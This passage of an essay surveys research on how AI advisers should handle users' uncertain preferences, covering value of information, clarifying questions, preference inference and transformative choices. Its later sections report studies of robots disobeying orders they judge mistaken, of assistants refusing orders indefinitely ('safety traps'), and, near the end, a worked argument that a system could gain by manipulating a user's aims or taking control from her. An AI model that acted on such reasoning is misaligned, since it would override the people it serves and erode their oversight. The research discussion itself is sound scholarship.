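The standard is less strict if her mistakes are about close calls. Suppose she always judges correctly when *w* is more than 0.05 from the threshold and guesses at random otherwise. She is then wrong one time in six but keeps three quarters of the gain. If she were wrong just as often overall, but equally likely to be wrong however strong her preference, she would keep only a sixth. Conditional advice therefore works for people who can recognise their strong preferences, even if they are unsure of their weak ones.

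### A question before the recommendation

The adviser could ask the patient, "Would you accept heavy side effects to raise your chance of survival from 60% to 70%?" One honest answer would help as much as the conditional recommendation, except for the trouble of asking. Mistakes in the patient's answer would do as much harm as before.

Asking questions works better than giving a conditional recommendation when several preferences matter at once. Three yes-or-no trade-offs can produce eight conditions, which is too many to read through, but three questions are manageable. A conditional recommendation, however, lets the patient keep her preferences private and reconsider them later without going back to the adviser.

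*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a formula for when a question is worth asking. The question's value is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best decision without the answer, minus the burden on the user. A question has no positive value as a source of information if no possible answer would change the adviser's beliefs, its authority to act or the value of what it could do next. "Do you dislike side effects?" fails this test because nearly every patient would say yes.

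*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which have to decide whether to interrupt a user or get on with the task. A common alternative is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, but that ignores the stakes. An agent that was two-thirds sure would act the same way whether it was choosing a medical treatment or a restaurant. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on the game of 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and led by up to 1.36 points of utility where asking carried a high penalty.

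The rule depends on the adviser's own estimate of how uncertain it is. An adviser that was wrongly certain that *w* was above 0.15 would calculate that asking was pointless. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that checks an agent's questions without relying on the agent's own estimate. The agent gets a planning problem with some facts missing and can ask a simulated person who knows them. Because each problem is a mathematical optimisation, a solver can compute how much worse the plan would be without each fact, so nobody has to rate the questions by eye.

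### A bare description

The adviser could also give the patient only the table. She would get the full benefit if she compared the treatments correctly, but she asked for help with that comparison. If she gave up and picked one of the three treatments at random, her average utility would be 0.517, compared with 0.600 if the adviser had told her to choose B.

| Reply | Average utility | What it requires |
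|---|---|---|
| "Choose B" | 0.600 | Nothing further |
| Conditional recommendation | 0.617 | She knows which side of the threshold she is on |
| Question, then recommendation | 0.617, less the cost of asking | She answers correctly, and the adviser asks about the right trade-off |
| Description of A, B and C | 0.617 | She compares the treatments correctly by herself |

The case for including the figures rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Economists call report Y a *garbling* of report X if someone who had only X could produce Y by leaving out details or adding random errors. In that case, anyone who makes the best use of what she reads will do at least as well with X as with Y, whatever her options and aims. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if Y is not a garbling of X, Y is more useful than X for some decision.

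"Choose B" is a garbling of the survival figures. An adviser that assumes a *w* of 0.15 will recommend B whenever A's survival rate is below 75%. A patient whose *w* is 0.15 loses nothing by hearing only the recommendation. But a patient whose *w* is 0.02 should have A if its survival rate is above 62%. She hears "choose B" whether the rate is 61% or 70%, so she cannot tell whether the advice suits her.

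The theorem assumes that using information takes no effort and that the user doesn't have to pay to find out more. Chen and colleagues' doctor does have to pay for tests, so buying fewer of them because of the AI's advice does not contradict the theorem.

The adviser can combine different kinds of reply. It could suggest B, add that A offers ten more points of survival but has heavy side effects, and tell the patient to choose A if she would accept that trade. A patient who can't judge *w* can then follow the suggestion, and one who can judge it can use the figures and the condition to decide.

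### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) describes a division of labour that fits this kind of reply. *Prediction* is using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. *Judgment* is finding out what the results of an action would be worth. A bank needs little judgment to refuse a payment it knows is fraudulent, but when it isn't sure, it has to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad to pay a thief.

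They also give an example from radiology, where a machine might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Somebody still has to decide how good or bad a biopsy would be in each of the three cases.

In one economic model, judgment takes time and effort, and prediction and judgment make each other more valuable as long as judgment isn't too difficult. A made-up job offer shows why. Turning it down is worth 6 to the user. If she accepts, the employer will send her either to the coast or to the capital, with even odds. Each place is worth either 10 or 0 to her, again with even odds, and she hasn't yet worked out which.

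- If she knows nothing more, accepting is worth 5 on average, so she stays and gets 6.
- If the adviser tells her where she would go, accepting is still worth 5, because she doesn't know how she would like it there. She stays and gets 6.
- If she works out how she would like each place but doesn't know where she would go, she accepts only if she would like both. Her average is 7.
- If she has both pieces of information, she accepts whenever the place would suit her. Her average is 8.

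A perfect forecast is worth nothing to the user until she has thought about what she wants, and then it is worth 1. An adviser that only improves its forecasts may therefore not help her much.

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could supply judgment, because an AI could not work out a person's utility function. The next section discusses whether an AI can now infer someone's aims from behaviour. Judgment is still needed when the evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities. In *The Economics of Professional Decision-Making*, MacLeod (2025) models doctors and judges under this kind of uncertainty and concludes that human values are an essential input to the best choice.

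### Building the user's costs into a model

A developer can leave the user's costs out of a predictive model or build them in. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this choice for yes-or-no outcomes. A user who could act unnecessarily or fail to act when she should have needs a threshold. She should act if the probability is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

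If missing a cancer is nine times as bad for a patient as a needless biopsy, she should have the biopsy when her risk of cancer is 10% or more. For a second patient, missing a cancer is only three times as bad, so her threshold is 25%. A model that reports a 15% risk is useful to both patients, so the first can choose the biopsy and the second can decline it. A model that has the nine-to-one ratio built in and reports only "biopsy" gives the second patient the wrong advice.

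Gans shows that building in the ratio can do damage even if every user shares it, because the way a developer scores errors in training also affects what the model learns. Developers usually combine the weighted errors with penalties for complexity. The weighted model may then stop distinguishing between cases that the user needs to tell apart, and no later adjustment can recover the difference.

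Gans works through an example in which half of all cases are positive. With one choice of numbers, a model trained without preferences sorts cases into a group with no risk and a group with a 90% risk. Building preferences in halfway lowers the 90% figure to 70%, because more negative cases end up in that group. A user who should act only above 80% can use the first model but not the second, because neither of the second model's groups reaches her threshold.

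Gans's general theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training a model without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good as building them into training, for every user who maximises expected utility. The main assumption is that building in preferences reduces the reward for learning fine distinctions. Gans finds that, for one common way of weighting errors, this assumption fails whenever either weight is above 1, and the weighted model can then be more informative.

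The theorem also requires that users can apply the threshold. If they find probabilities too hard to use, Gans argues, a model with preferences built in can serve them better because it does the calculation for them. This applies to the patient who would otherwise pick a treatment at random. A conversational adviser can instead keep its probabilities separate from preferences, ask the user how bad each outcome would be for her, and then do the arithmetic.

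Gans applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models to give answers that people rate highly. This training improves answers if the ratings reflect a stable and accurate goal. When users want different things, training the model towards one fixed mixture of qualities makes it less adaptable.

### Medical systems with a fixed goal

This question has already caused a dispute in medicine over IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, the system ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life.

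A system that ranked the three treatments by survival would put A first. If *w* is spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, A is the wrong choice for two thirds of patients. Giving everyone A produces an average utility of 0.550. That is four times as far below the best possible result as the average from giving everyone B.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warns that medical AI with fixed and hidden value judgements could return medicine to a more paternalistic style of care. She wants *value-flexible* AI, which responds to each patient's goals and helps doctors discuss them. She thinks a system that explicitly prompted patients to reflect on their values could promote their autonomy.

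Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks what machine learning could do for personalised medicine, and fails to distinguish giving evidence-based advice from making the decision. The last point is the strongest, because a system that shows A has the best survival rate has only supplied evidence if the doctor and patient then decide. That defence works if the system labels its ranking as a ranking by survival and shows the figures. If it heads the list "recommended treatments" instead, it has made the trade-off for them and hidden the information they need to make it differently. Personalised medicine might show that this patient's chances are 74% and 58% instead of 70% and 60%, but she would still have to decide whether the difference is worth the side effects.

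Labelling the goal may not be enough, because the user's aims determine which prediction matters as well as how to weigh it. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, a patient who would put up with chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. Bob, who is advising her, might expect a system trained to maximise life-years to suit her. But if the system estimates that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth, it might recommend palliative care, and without an explanation neither of them would know why. Bob can't tell from the system's goal alone whether to follow its advice. Alice needs the probability of being alive on a particular date, and an adviser wouldn't know to calculate it until it had asked what she was hoping for.

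Researchers have tried to build systems of the kind McDougall wants. *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model* (2023) describes a prototype that collects patients' values and concerns, stores them as numbers and uses them to help rank treatments.

Language models can recognize a patient's values from a single sentence, but may not change their recommendations much in response. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of twelve, such as putting quality of life before length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so patients who didn't state their values would get different advice depending on the model.

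All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. A small change may be correct, because a patient's values should not affect the advice when one treatment is best for nearly everyone. But when Basu could say in advance which way the rating should move, Gemini 3 Pro's moved that way only 62.5% of the time, which is more worrying. DeepSeek-R1's always did. Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering did not help. Basu's experiment was a pilot, with two cases, a single run of each combination and ratings that the models gave themselves.

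### Do language models ask?

An adviser that doesn't know the user's aims can ask, but language models seldom do. For *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) collected 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs and examined the first reply to each. The models asked for clarification in between 6.7% and 11.9% of replies, depending on how users phrased their requests. Nearly half of the requests come from chats recorded in 2023, so current models may behave differently. The researchers also left out health questions.

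A low rate of clarifying questions can be reasonable, because some requests already say enough, such as one for a quiet laptop under $1,500 with a 14-inch screen. But Baek and colleagues identified a group of long messages that contained little usable information. Only 19% of these got a direct answer, compared with 67% of ordinary requests, and models asked clarifying questions in response to 8.1% of them, hardly more than usual. Short messages that were openly vague got the most questions. The models seem to have responded more to how incomplete a request looked than to how much information was missing.

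Giving a model more information about the user can make it ask fewer questions. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) wrote 30 requests for advice and invented 10 users. For each request, they noted which facts about the user could make the obvious advice unsafe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon. They tested five models, using another language model as the judge.

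When the five models had no background on the user, their replies mentioned between 1.8 and 2.6 missing facts on average, depending on the model. When they had a short summary of the user, as they would from a memory feature, the average fell for all five, to between 1.1 and 2.2. Some drop is natural, since the models had fewer facts left to ask about. But the share of replies that made up facts rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, which suggests that the models treated the summary as complete.

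Litvak and Liu propose a checklist of six areas of a person's life, such as health, deadlines, dependants and feelings, with each item marked "unknown" until the model learns about it. With the checklist and no summary, the replies mentioned 3.5 to 5.8 missing facts. Because the checklist prompts the model to mention missing facts, a follow-up test on Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence. In that test, they answered the model's questions from the user's profile and had it advise again. The judge's rating of the advice's usefulness, out of 5, rose by 0.27 with the checklist and fell by 0.11 without it. When the model also had the summary, the final ratings with and without the checklist differed by only 0.06.

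Many of these missing facts concern the user's circumstances, which affect what she can do and what would happen to her. Fewer tests look at questions about her goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) found that three open models asked between two and six questions on average in planning tasks for a human and a robot. Most of the questions were about how a plan fitted the person's goals. For Qwen3.5-27B, fewer than a fifth were only about what the goals were.

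*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on simulated users who answered questions but volunteered nothing. The models had up to five turns but asked an average of only 1.42 questions. In 29.0% of cases, their tailored reply matched the user's preferences less well than a generic reply did. This shows that tailoring an answer after asking too little can be worse than not tailoring it. The preferences were about how to explain an answer, such as how much jargon to use, so the result doesn't show that models would misjudge a trade-off between survival and side effects.

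Telling a model to ask more questions does not reliably help. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which this instruction made models perform worse. Training may work better. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues remove answers from a complete user profile one at a time and train a model to ask the questions that would restore them. They report that the model became significantly better at drawing out preferences. However, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as scarce in practice.

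Talking about a decision may also change the user's answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared people who talked through dilemmas with a language model to people who received AI material they couldn't interact with. Although the model's instructions named no values and barred it from recommending an action, the conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards their own interests and away from other people's. After a long conversation about side effects, a patient may therefore report a different *w* from the one she would have given that morning, and neither answer is obviously truer. If the treatment can wait, the adviser can suggest that she come back to the question another day.

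## Can an AI know a person's aims better than the person does?

If a patient's answer about side effects can change over one long conversation, an adviser may doubt that it is the best evidence of what she wants. The adviser might instead rely on months of her messages and past choices. Whether it would learn more from these than from asking her depends on which kind of knowledge it claims to have.

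An adviser may predict that the user with the job offer will accept it, which anyone can test by waiting to see what she does. It may also predict that she will be glad she accepted. Testing this means asking her in a year or two and estimating how she would have felt had she stayed, since she might have been glad of that too. Or it may claim that accepting would be good for her. She might be glad she accepted and still be worse off, so testing this claim also requires an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about that.

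One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. An adviser can be nearly certain that a smoker will buy cigarettes tomorrow without thinking that he will be glad of it in 20 years. Most of the evidence about what machines know of people concerns their choices, because claims about choices are by far the easiest to check.

### How a machine infers aims from choices

Researchers call the standard method *inverse reinforcement learning*. The machine observes what someone does and searches for the aims that would best explain it. It needs an assumption about how aims lead to actions, and the usual one is that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip, especially when the options are close. For two options A and B:

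log(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (u(A) − u(B))

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, *u* is utility, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. Suppose a user orders Thai food over Italian nine times out of ten, which is odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so if β is 1, the gap in utility is 2.2. If she also takes a better-paid project over a more interesting one six times out of ten, the same calculation gives a gap of only 0.4. On these figures, the choice of dinner matters over five times as much to her as the choice of project.

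More likely, choosing between projects is harder, so β is lower there. But the choices show only β multiplied by the gap, so the machine cannot separate the two without assuming something about one of them.

Beliefs cause the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model, used by both economists and computer scientists, that explains people's choices by how patient they are, what they want and what they expect each action to lead to. With three possible situations and two actions in each, observed choices provide only three numbers for estimating the model's 22 unknowns. Researchers make further assumptions to estimate them.

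Someone who drives to work every day may dislike buses, or may not know that a new bus route passes her door. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that a machine can mistake people's beliefs and constraints for preferences. A model that makes this mistake may still predict her journeys perfectly until she learns of the new route.

### Unusual aims and mistakes

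Suppose a user has turned down five good jobs in other cities. An adviser could explain this in several ways.

| Her aim | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To stay near her family | She picks what serves her aim | Declines |
| To advance her career | She overestimates how badly moves turn out | Declines |
| To get away from her family | She picks what serves her aim worst | Declines |

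If she wants to stay near her family, the adviser should help her find work locally. If she wants to advance her career, it should tell her how such moves usually turn out. The bottom row is absurd, but it fits the five refusals as well as the other two rows do.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person by a *reward function*, which stands for her aims, and a *planner*, which turns aims into behaviour and includes all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any aims, because a planner can ignore the aims and produce the behaviour anyway. Watching her in more situations does not help, because the result holds even if the machine already knows what she would do in every situation.

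A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation of what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state it, and they find that the simplest ones are useless. One is that she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. And if any explanation fits, reversing both her aims and the way she acts on them gives another that fits and is barely longer. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it must therefore be much longer, though they don't prove this.

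They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob is betting as though he has them. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob romantically, have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose, and be calling to let him win. Her call fits both aims, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it.

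An observer could watch Alice play a hand when she knows Bob's cards, but this helps only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly when she has the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and they point out that people must share many of them, because people routinely judge each other's aims and often agree. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine learning what someone wants. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions, including some that are wrong about an unusual person.

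### More data, and better data

A longer record of a person's life does not necessarily show what the person wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two people who would leave identical records but want different things. Any method that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however long the record is. A direct and reliable statement of what the person wants could distinguish the two.

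Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about bias in *From Observation to Intervention*. Imagine a diner who remembers a quarter of her bad meals as good ones. A restaurant that serves good meals 60% of the time seems to her to serve them 70% of the time, and one that serves them 20% of the time seems to serve them 40% of the time. Her visits will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner whose restaurants really do serve good meals 70% and 40% of the time, so anyone who sees only the visits can't tell which diner she is. The biased diner still ranks the two restaurants correctly. But if she enjoys her own cooking 65% of the time and judges it accurately, she might wrongly prefer the better restaurant to cooking at home.

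A bias that grows with confidence can do more damage. Biechy and colleagues show that someone who explains away bad results from an option she already believes in may keep choosing it forever, even though a better one is available. They also show that an observer can detect this bias by making the favourite fail many times in a row and seeing whether she carries on with it after an unbiased person would have given up. The test can miss the diner's kind of bias, which does not depend on what she already believes. An adviser also could not decently run this test with jobs or medical treatments.

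Asking people about their aims takes less effort, as the previous section discussed, but their answers also need interpretation. The business students answered honestly and still left out objectives they later ranked among their most important.

A machine has to assume something about how people choose, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this by having a machine infer the aims of simulated people with various biases. The inferences were far worse when the machine treated everyone as nearly rational than when it knew about the biases. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a small reward nearby instead of a larger one further off. The machine concluded that she valued the two about equally.

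Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They show that even a very mild error in the assumed link between aims and behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred aims. Nobody has an exact model of human choice, so some error of this kind is certain.

People are also still learning what suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until her average loss from mistakes falls to zero. In general, her behaviour shows which action she prefers in each situation, but not how she compares the others. An adviser needs those comparisons whenever her favourite option is unavailable, and it needs to know how strong her preferences are whenever the outcomes are uncertain, as in the umbrella example.

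### Following orders or serving aims

Despite these limits, acting on an estimate of someone's aims can serve her better than following her instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows a person's orders with one that uses the orders as evidence of what she wants.

Suppose a woman prefers either tea or coffee, a robot begins with no idea which, and she orders the one she prefers 80% of the time. She has ordered tea three times and now orders coffee. The probability that she prefers tea is

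(0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8) = 0.1024 / 0.1088, or about 94%.

A robot that estimates its user's aims brings her tea. An obedient robot brings her preferred drink 80% of the time, no matter how long it works for her, while the robot that estimates her aims approaches 100% as she gives more orders.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her aims. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot obeys. She can gain from the robot's judgment only if she lets it disobey her sometimes.

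All this depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. Perhaps she asked for coffee because she slept badly, and the model leaves out sleep. The robot would then mistake a reasonable request for an error. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that overlooked things the person cared about sometimes did worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more often at first, but still did better than obedient ones in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too much in a robot's model rather than too little. They also suggest having the robot obey the first few orders while it checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it should keep obeying.

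They conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. An adviser has an easier option, which is to mention that she usually has tea and let her decide. The section on paternalism below covers whether an adviser may ever act against aims she has clearly stated.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies this idea to an assistant that helps someone build a structure in a world based on the game Minecraft without knowing in advance what the person wants to build. Such an assistant has no incentive to deceive, because it succeeds only if the person's real goal is met, but it needs an accurate model of how people respond to it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains the assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, without estimating her aims. That may be a sensible default when her aims are unclear, but an assistant trained this way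 can't tell her which of two jobs to take once both are open to her.

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig (2026) studies an assistant that knows about dangers the person cannot see and may refuse her orders. He identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant keeps her from harm indefinitely but never gets her where she wants to go. An adviser that talked someone out of every risky career move would do the same.

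### How well do machines predict individuals?

Language models can now predict much of what people say about themselves. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions as that person. The model matched a person's answers to a large social survey about 69% of the time. People matched their own answers only about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. It predicted their behaviour in economic games less well.

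In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got weaker results with "digital twins" of people, built from extensive survey data. They compared the twins with the originals on 164 measures in 19 new studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's answers, and varied less. A model that reproduces someone's opinions on familiar topics well may still be poor at predicting what she will do in a new situation, which is where she would want advice.

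Doctors need such predictions because unconscious patients cannot say what treatment they want. Relatives usually speak for them. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Earlier, William Smucker and colleagues had found that assuming each elderly patient wanted what most patients wanted worked about as well as asking the surrogate the patient had chosen. A machine could therefore predict patients' wishes better than relatives do, even if it knew little about each patient.

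In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a more ambitious system called a *personalised patient preference predictor*, which would also learn from the patient's own emails and posts. In these studies, a prediction is correct if it matches what patients say they would want, so the studies do not show that the patients would have been glad of the treatment.

Another kind of system tries to infer people's motives. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records what people do on their computers and uses a language model to connect scattered observations into explanations, such as that a student who uses AI for her homework loves learning but has taken on too much. On a scale from −3 to 3, users rated these explanations deeper than those of an earlier system (1.17 compared with −0.37) but less accurate (1.30 compared with 1.72). In a trial with 12 people,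 an assistant guided by the explanations was better at addressing what participants rated as their underlying needs.

Zhao and colleagues hope that such a system will tell people things about themselves that they had not noticed. But if the only check is whether the user agrees, it is hard to tell a discovery from a flattering or merely plausible story. A better test would be to write down what each explanation predicts about the user's later choices or feelings, keep the prediction from the user, and see whether it comes true.

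Predicting from other people's choices can also pass their mistakes on to the user, even when the prediction is accurate. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, discuss systems that recommend whatever satisfied "consumers like you". They point out that people like the user wouldn't need advice if they already chose well.

### Choices between options on a par

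Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks how much AI could help even if it had no biases and drew the right conclusions from all existing data. His answer depends on the kind of choice. He calls a choice *easy* if the user can in principle rank all her options, however much work that takes. For easy choices, AI can find options she missed, improve her probability estimates and save her time. For example, it can tell someone who has never eaten shellfish that roughly 3% of people are allergic.

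In other choices, neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options *on a par*. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. For many people, an extra $500 a year for the doctor would not settle the choice, although a small improvement to either career would settle it if the two were exactly equal in value.

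Chang holds that a person can *commit* to one of two such options, which gives her a new reason to choose it, or *drift* into one without endorsing it. An observer can't tell from her behaviour which happened. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it next time too, just as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis, she may play football next week, just as if she didn't care which she played.

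Villiger worries that an AI would report a preference when the user still had to decide what kind of person to be. He suggests that developers program systems to look for choices in which the values differ in kind and neither dominates, but he only sketches how. An adviser could also ask a user choosing between two careers whether an extra $500 from one would settle the choice. If it would, the careers were nearly equal. If it wouldn't, they may be on a par, or the user may not know enough about them yet, in which case more information could help.

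### Choices that change the chooser

Villiger's strongest claim is about what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative* choices, of which parenthood is the standard example. According to Paul, a person cannot know what being a parent is like until she becomes one, and becoming one may change what she cares about. So she cannot assign parenthood a value in advance, and calculating its expected utility seems impossible.

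An AI could collect reports from thousands of parents to advise a woman deciding whether to have a child. Villiger replies that she couldn't interpret their numbers, because each person's utility scale has its own zero and unit. To convert between two scales, she would need two outcomes whose values she could match on both, and he doubts that such outcomes exist. Ratings in words, such as "rather liked", are easier to collect but imprecise.

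He also raises a dilemma about the personalised predictor. If it uses reports from parents who resemble her, the values are theirs. If it uses patterns from her own life, such as a tendency to enjoy whatever she has written about warmly, the values are hers but do not concern parenthood.

The dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Every prediction about something new combines facts about the individual with a generalisation from other cases. Villiger accepts such predictions about shellfish allergies and about films a Netflix user hasn't seen. If most people who resembled her before they had children, and who wrote about children as she does, were later glad they had them, that is evidence about how she would feel, even though no single piece of it is about both her and parenthood. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, the adviser can weigh them by how well each has predicted in the past.

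The problem of scales is also smaller for ordinary choices. The traveller who put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff used only her own preferences. If most similar travellers put it there too, an adviser can predict where a newcomer would put it without comparing different people's happiness. This works less well for parenthood, because having a child may also change how much a person values everything they would compare it with.

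That change in her values is the more serious difficulty. Suppose an AI could supply every number on one common scale, which is more than Villiger thinks possible:

| | By her present aims | By the aims she would then have |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a child** | 4 | 9 |
| **Has no child** | 6 | 7 |

She would be glad of either life once she was living it. Let λ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that she gives to her present aims. Having a child is worth 4λ + 9(1 − λ), and not having one is worth 6λ + 7(1 − λ), so having a child is worth more if λ is below one half. Villiger is right that she could not learn what λ ought to be from any amount of data about parents, but the adviser can show her that her answer depends on λ.

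But Villiger goes too far in concluding that AI cannot make such choices rational, because sometimes the weight makes no difference. Suppose the user doesn't want a child now, and the evidence suggests that someone like her would regret becoming a parent and would be content without a child. Her present aims and both sets of possible future aims then favour the same choice. She can make it without λ or a common scale if she has fairly reliable predictions of how she would feel. Those predictions may have to come from other people's experience, which an AI can gather more widely than she can.

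### The advice of an ideal self

Predicting that the user will be glad of a choice doesn't establish that it is good for her. Some philosophers have tried to determine what is good for her by asking what she would advise herself to do if she knew everything relevant.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton considers what the informed Lonnie would want for the real Lonnie because the informed Lonnie isn't thirsty himself.

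Michael Smith (not the philosopher whose work on the drug case is discussed above) defends a similar view of what people have reason to do. He stresses that the ideal self advises the real person rather than setting an example to copy. Suppose a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The real man might lose his temper on the way, so his ideal self would advise him to leave.

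This ideal adviser's wishes count because they grow out of the user's own character and concerns. An AI system's wishes do not, so however much it knows, it can at most try to predict what an informed version of the user would want. It could plausibly do this for Lonnie, who lacks one fact and would change his mind at once on hearing it, but it can also simply tell him the fact and see what he then wants.

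David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could have full information in the sense that these theories need. To judge between two lives, the ideal self must know what living each is like. An Amish farmer's life may feel as it does partly because the farmer has never known anything else, and nobody can experience that after trying city life. If the ideal self samples the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each before trying the next, it is unclear how it could compare them at the end. Sobel also worried that an ideal self might see its real counterpart's limited life as a brilliant person would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that such a life was not worth living.

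Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person would have to change a great deal to take in so much information. Temperament affects which facts move a person and how vividly she can imagine them. Someone able to grasp every possible life might be so unlike her that she would have no reason to care what they wanted for her.

These objections are serious for any theory that defines a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. They are much less serious for the claim that a particular fact would improve a particular choice, which is all that ordinary advice requires. They matter again when an adviser tells a user that she would agree with it if she understood. The more she would have to change before agreeing, the less weight that claim deserves.

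### When advice changes the aims

An adviser can also make its own predictions come true. Villiger takes an example from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in which a film service recommends a type of film that a viewer only half enjoys. The service could revise its estimate of her taste, or it could keep recommending similar films. People tend to like things more as they become familiar, so she may come to enjoy them. The service's predictions become more accurate in both cases, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether it learned her taste or changed it.

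Bundorf, Polyakova and Ming Tai-Seale found signs of something similar in a randomised trial, published as a working paper in 2019, of older Americans choosing insurance plans for prescription drugs. Some used software that estimated what each plan would cost them personally, and some of these people also saw an expert score for each plan. The software led more people to change plans and saved them money. The researchers' statistical model suggested that it changed how much weight people gave to a plan's features, as well as what they knew about them.

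Bundorf and Polyakova interpret the trial as being about people who do not fully know their own preferences, which is a natural reading. Few people have a settled view on how much extra premium they would pay to avoid a given risk of a large bill, and someone who knew exactly how she valued each feature of a plan would have no reason to revise those values because of a score. But the data also fit another reading, in which people deferred to the expert and adopted the weights behind the score. Both readings predict the same purchases, so the purchases cannot show which is right. This is the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

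The risk is greater if a system gains from changing what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can happen even when its goal is to satisfy the user's real aims. Suppose it can satisfy her present aims to a level of 0.50. It could instead talk her into simpler aims that it can satisfy completely, at a level of 1, and her life would then score 0.495 by her old ones. If the system thinks there is a 2% chance that the new aims are what she really wants, the expected value of changing them is

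0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.495 = 0.505.

This is slightly more than 0.50, so the system changes her aims, although it is 98% sure that they are not the ones that count. Armstrong and Mindermann see a troubling implication in Milli and colleagues' argument against blind obedience. If a machine can serve someone better by disobeying her mistaken orders, it may serve her better still by taking control away from her.

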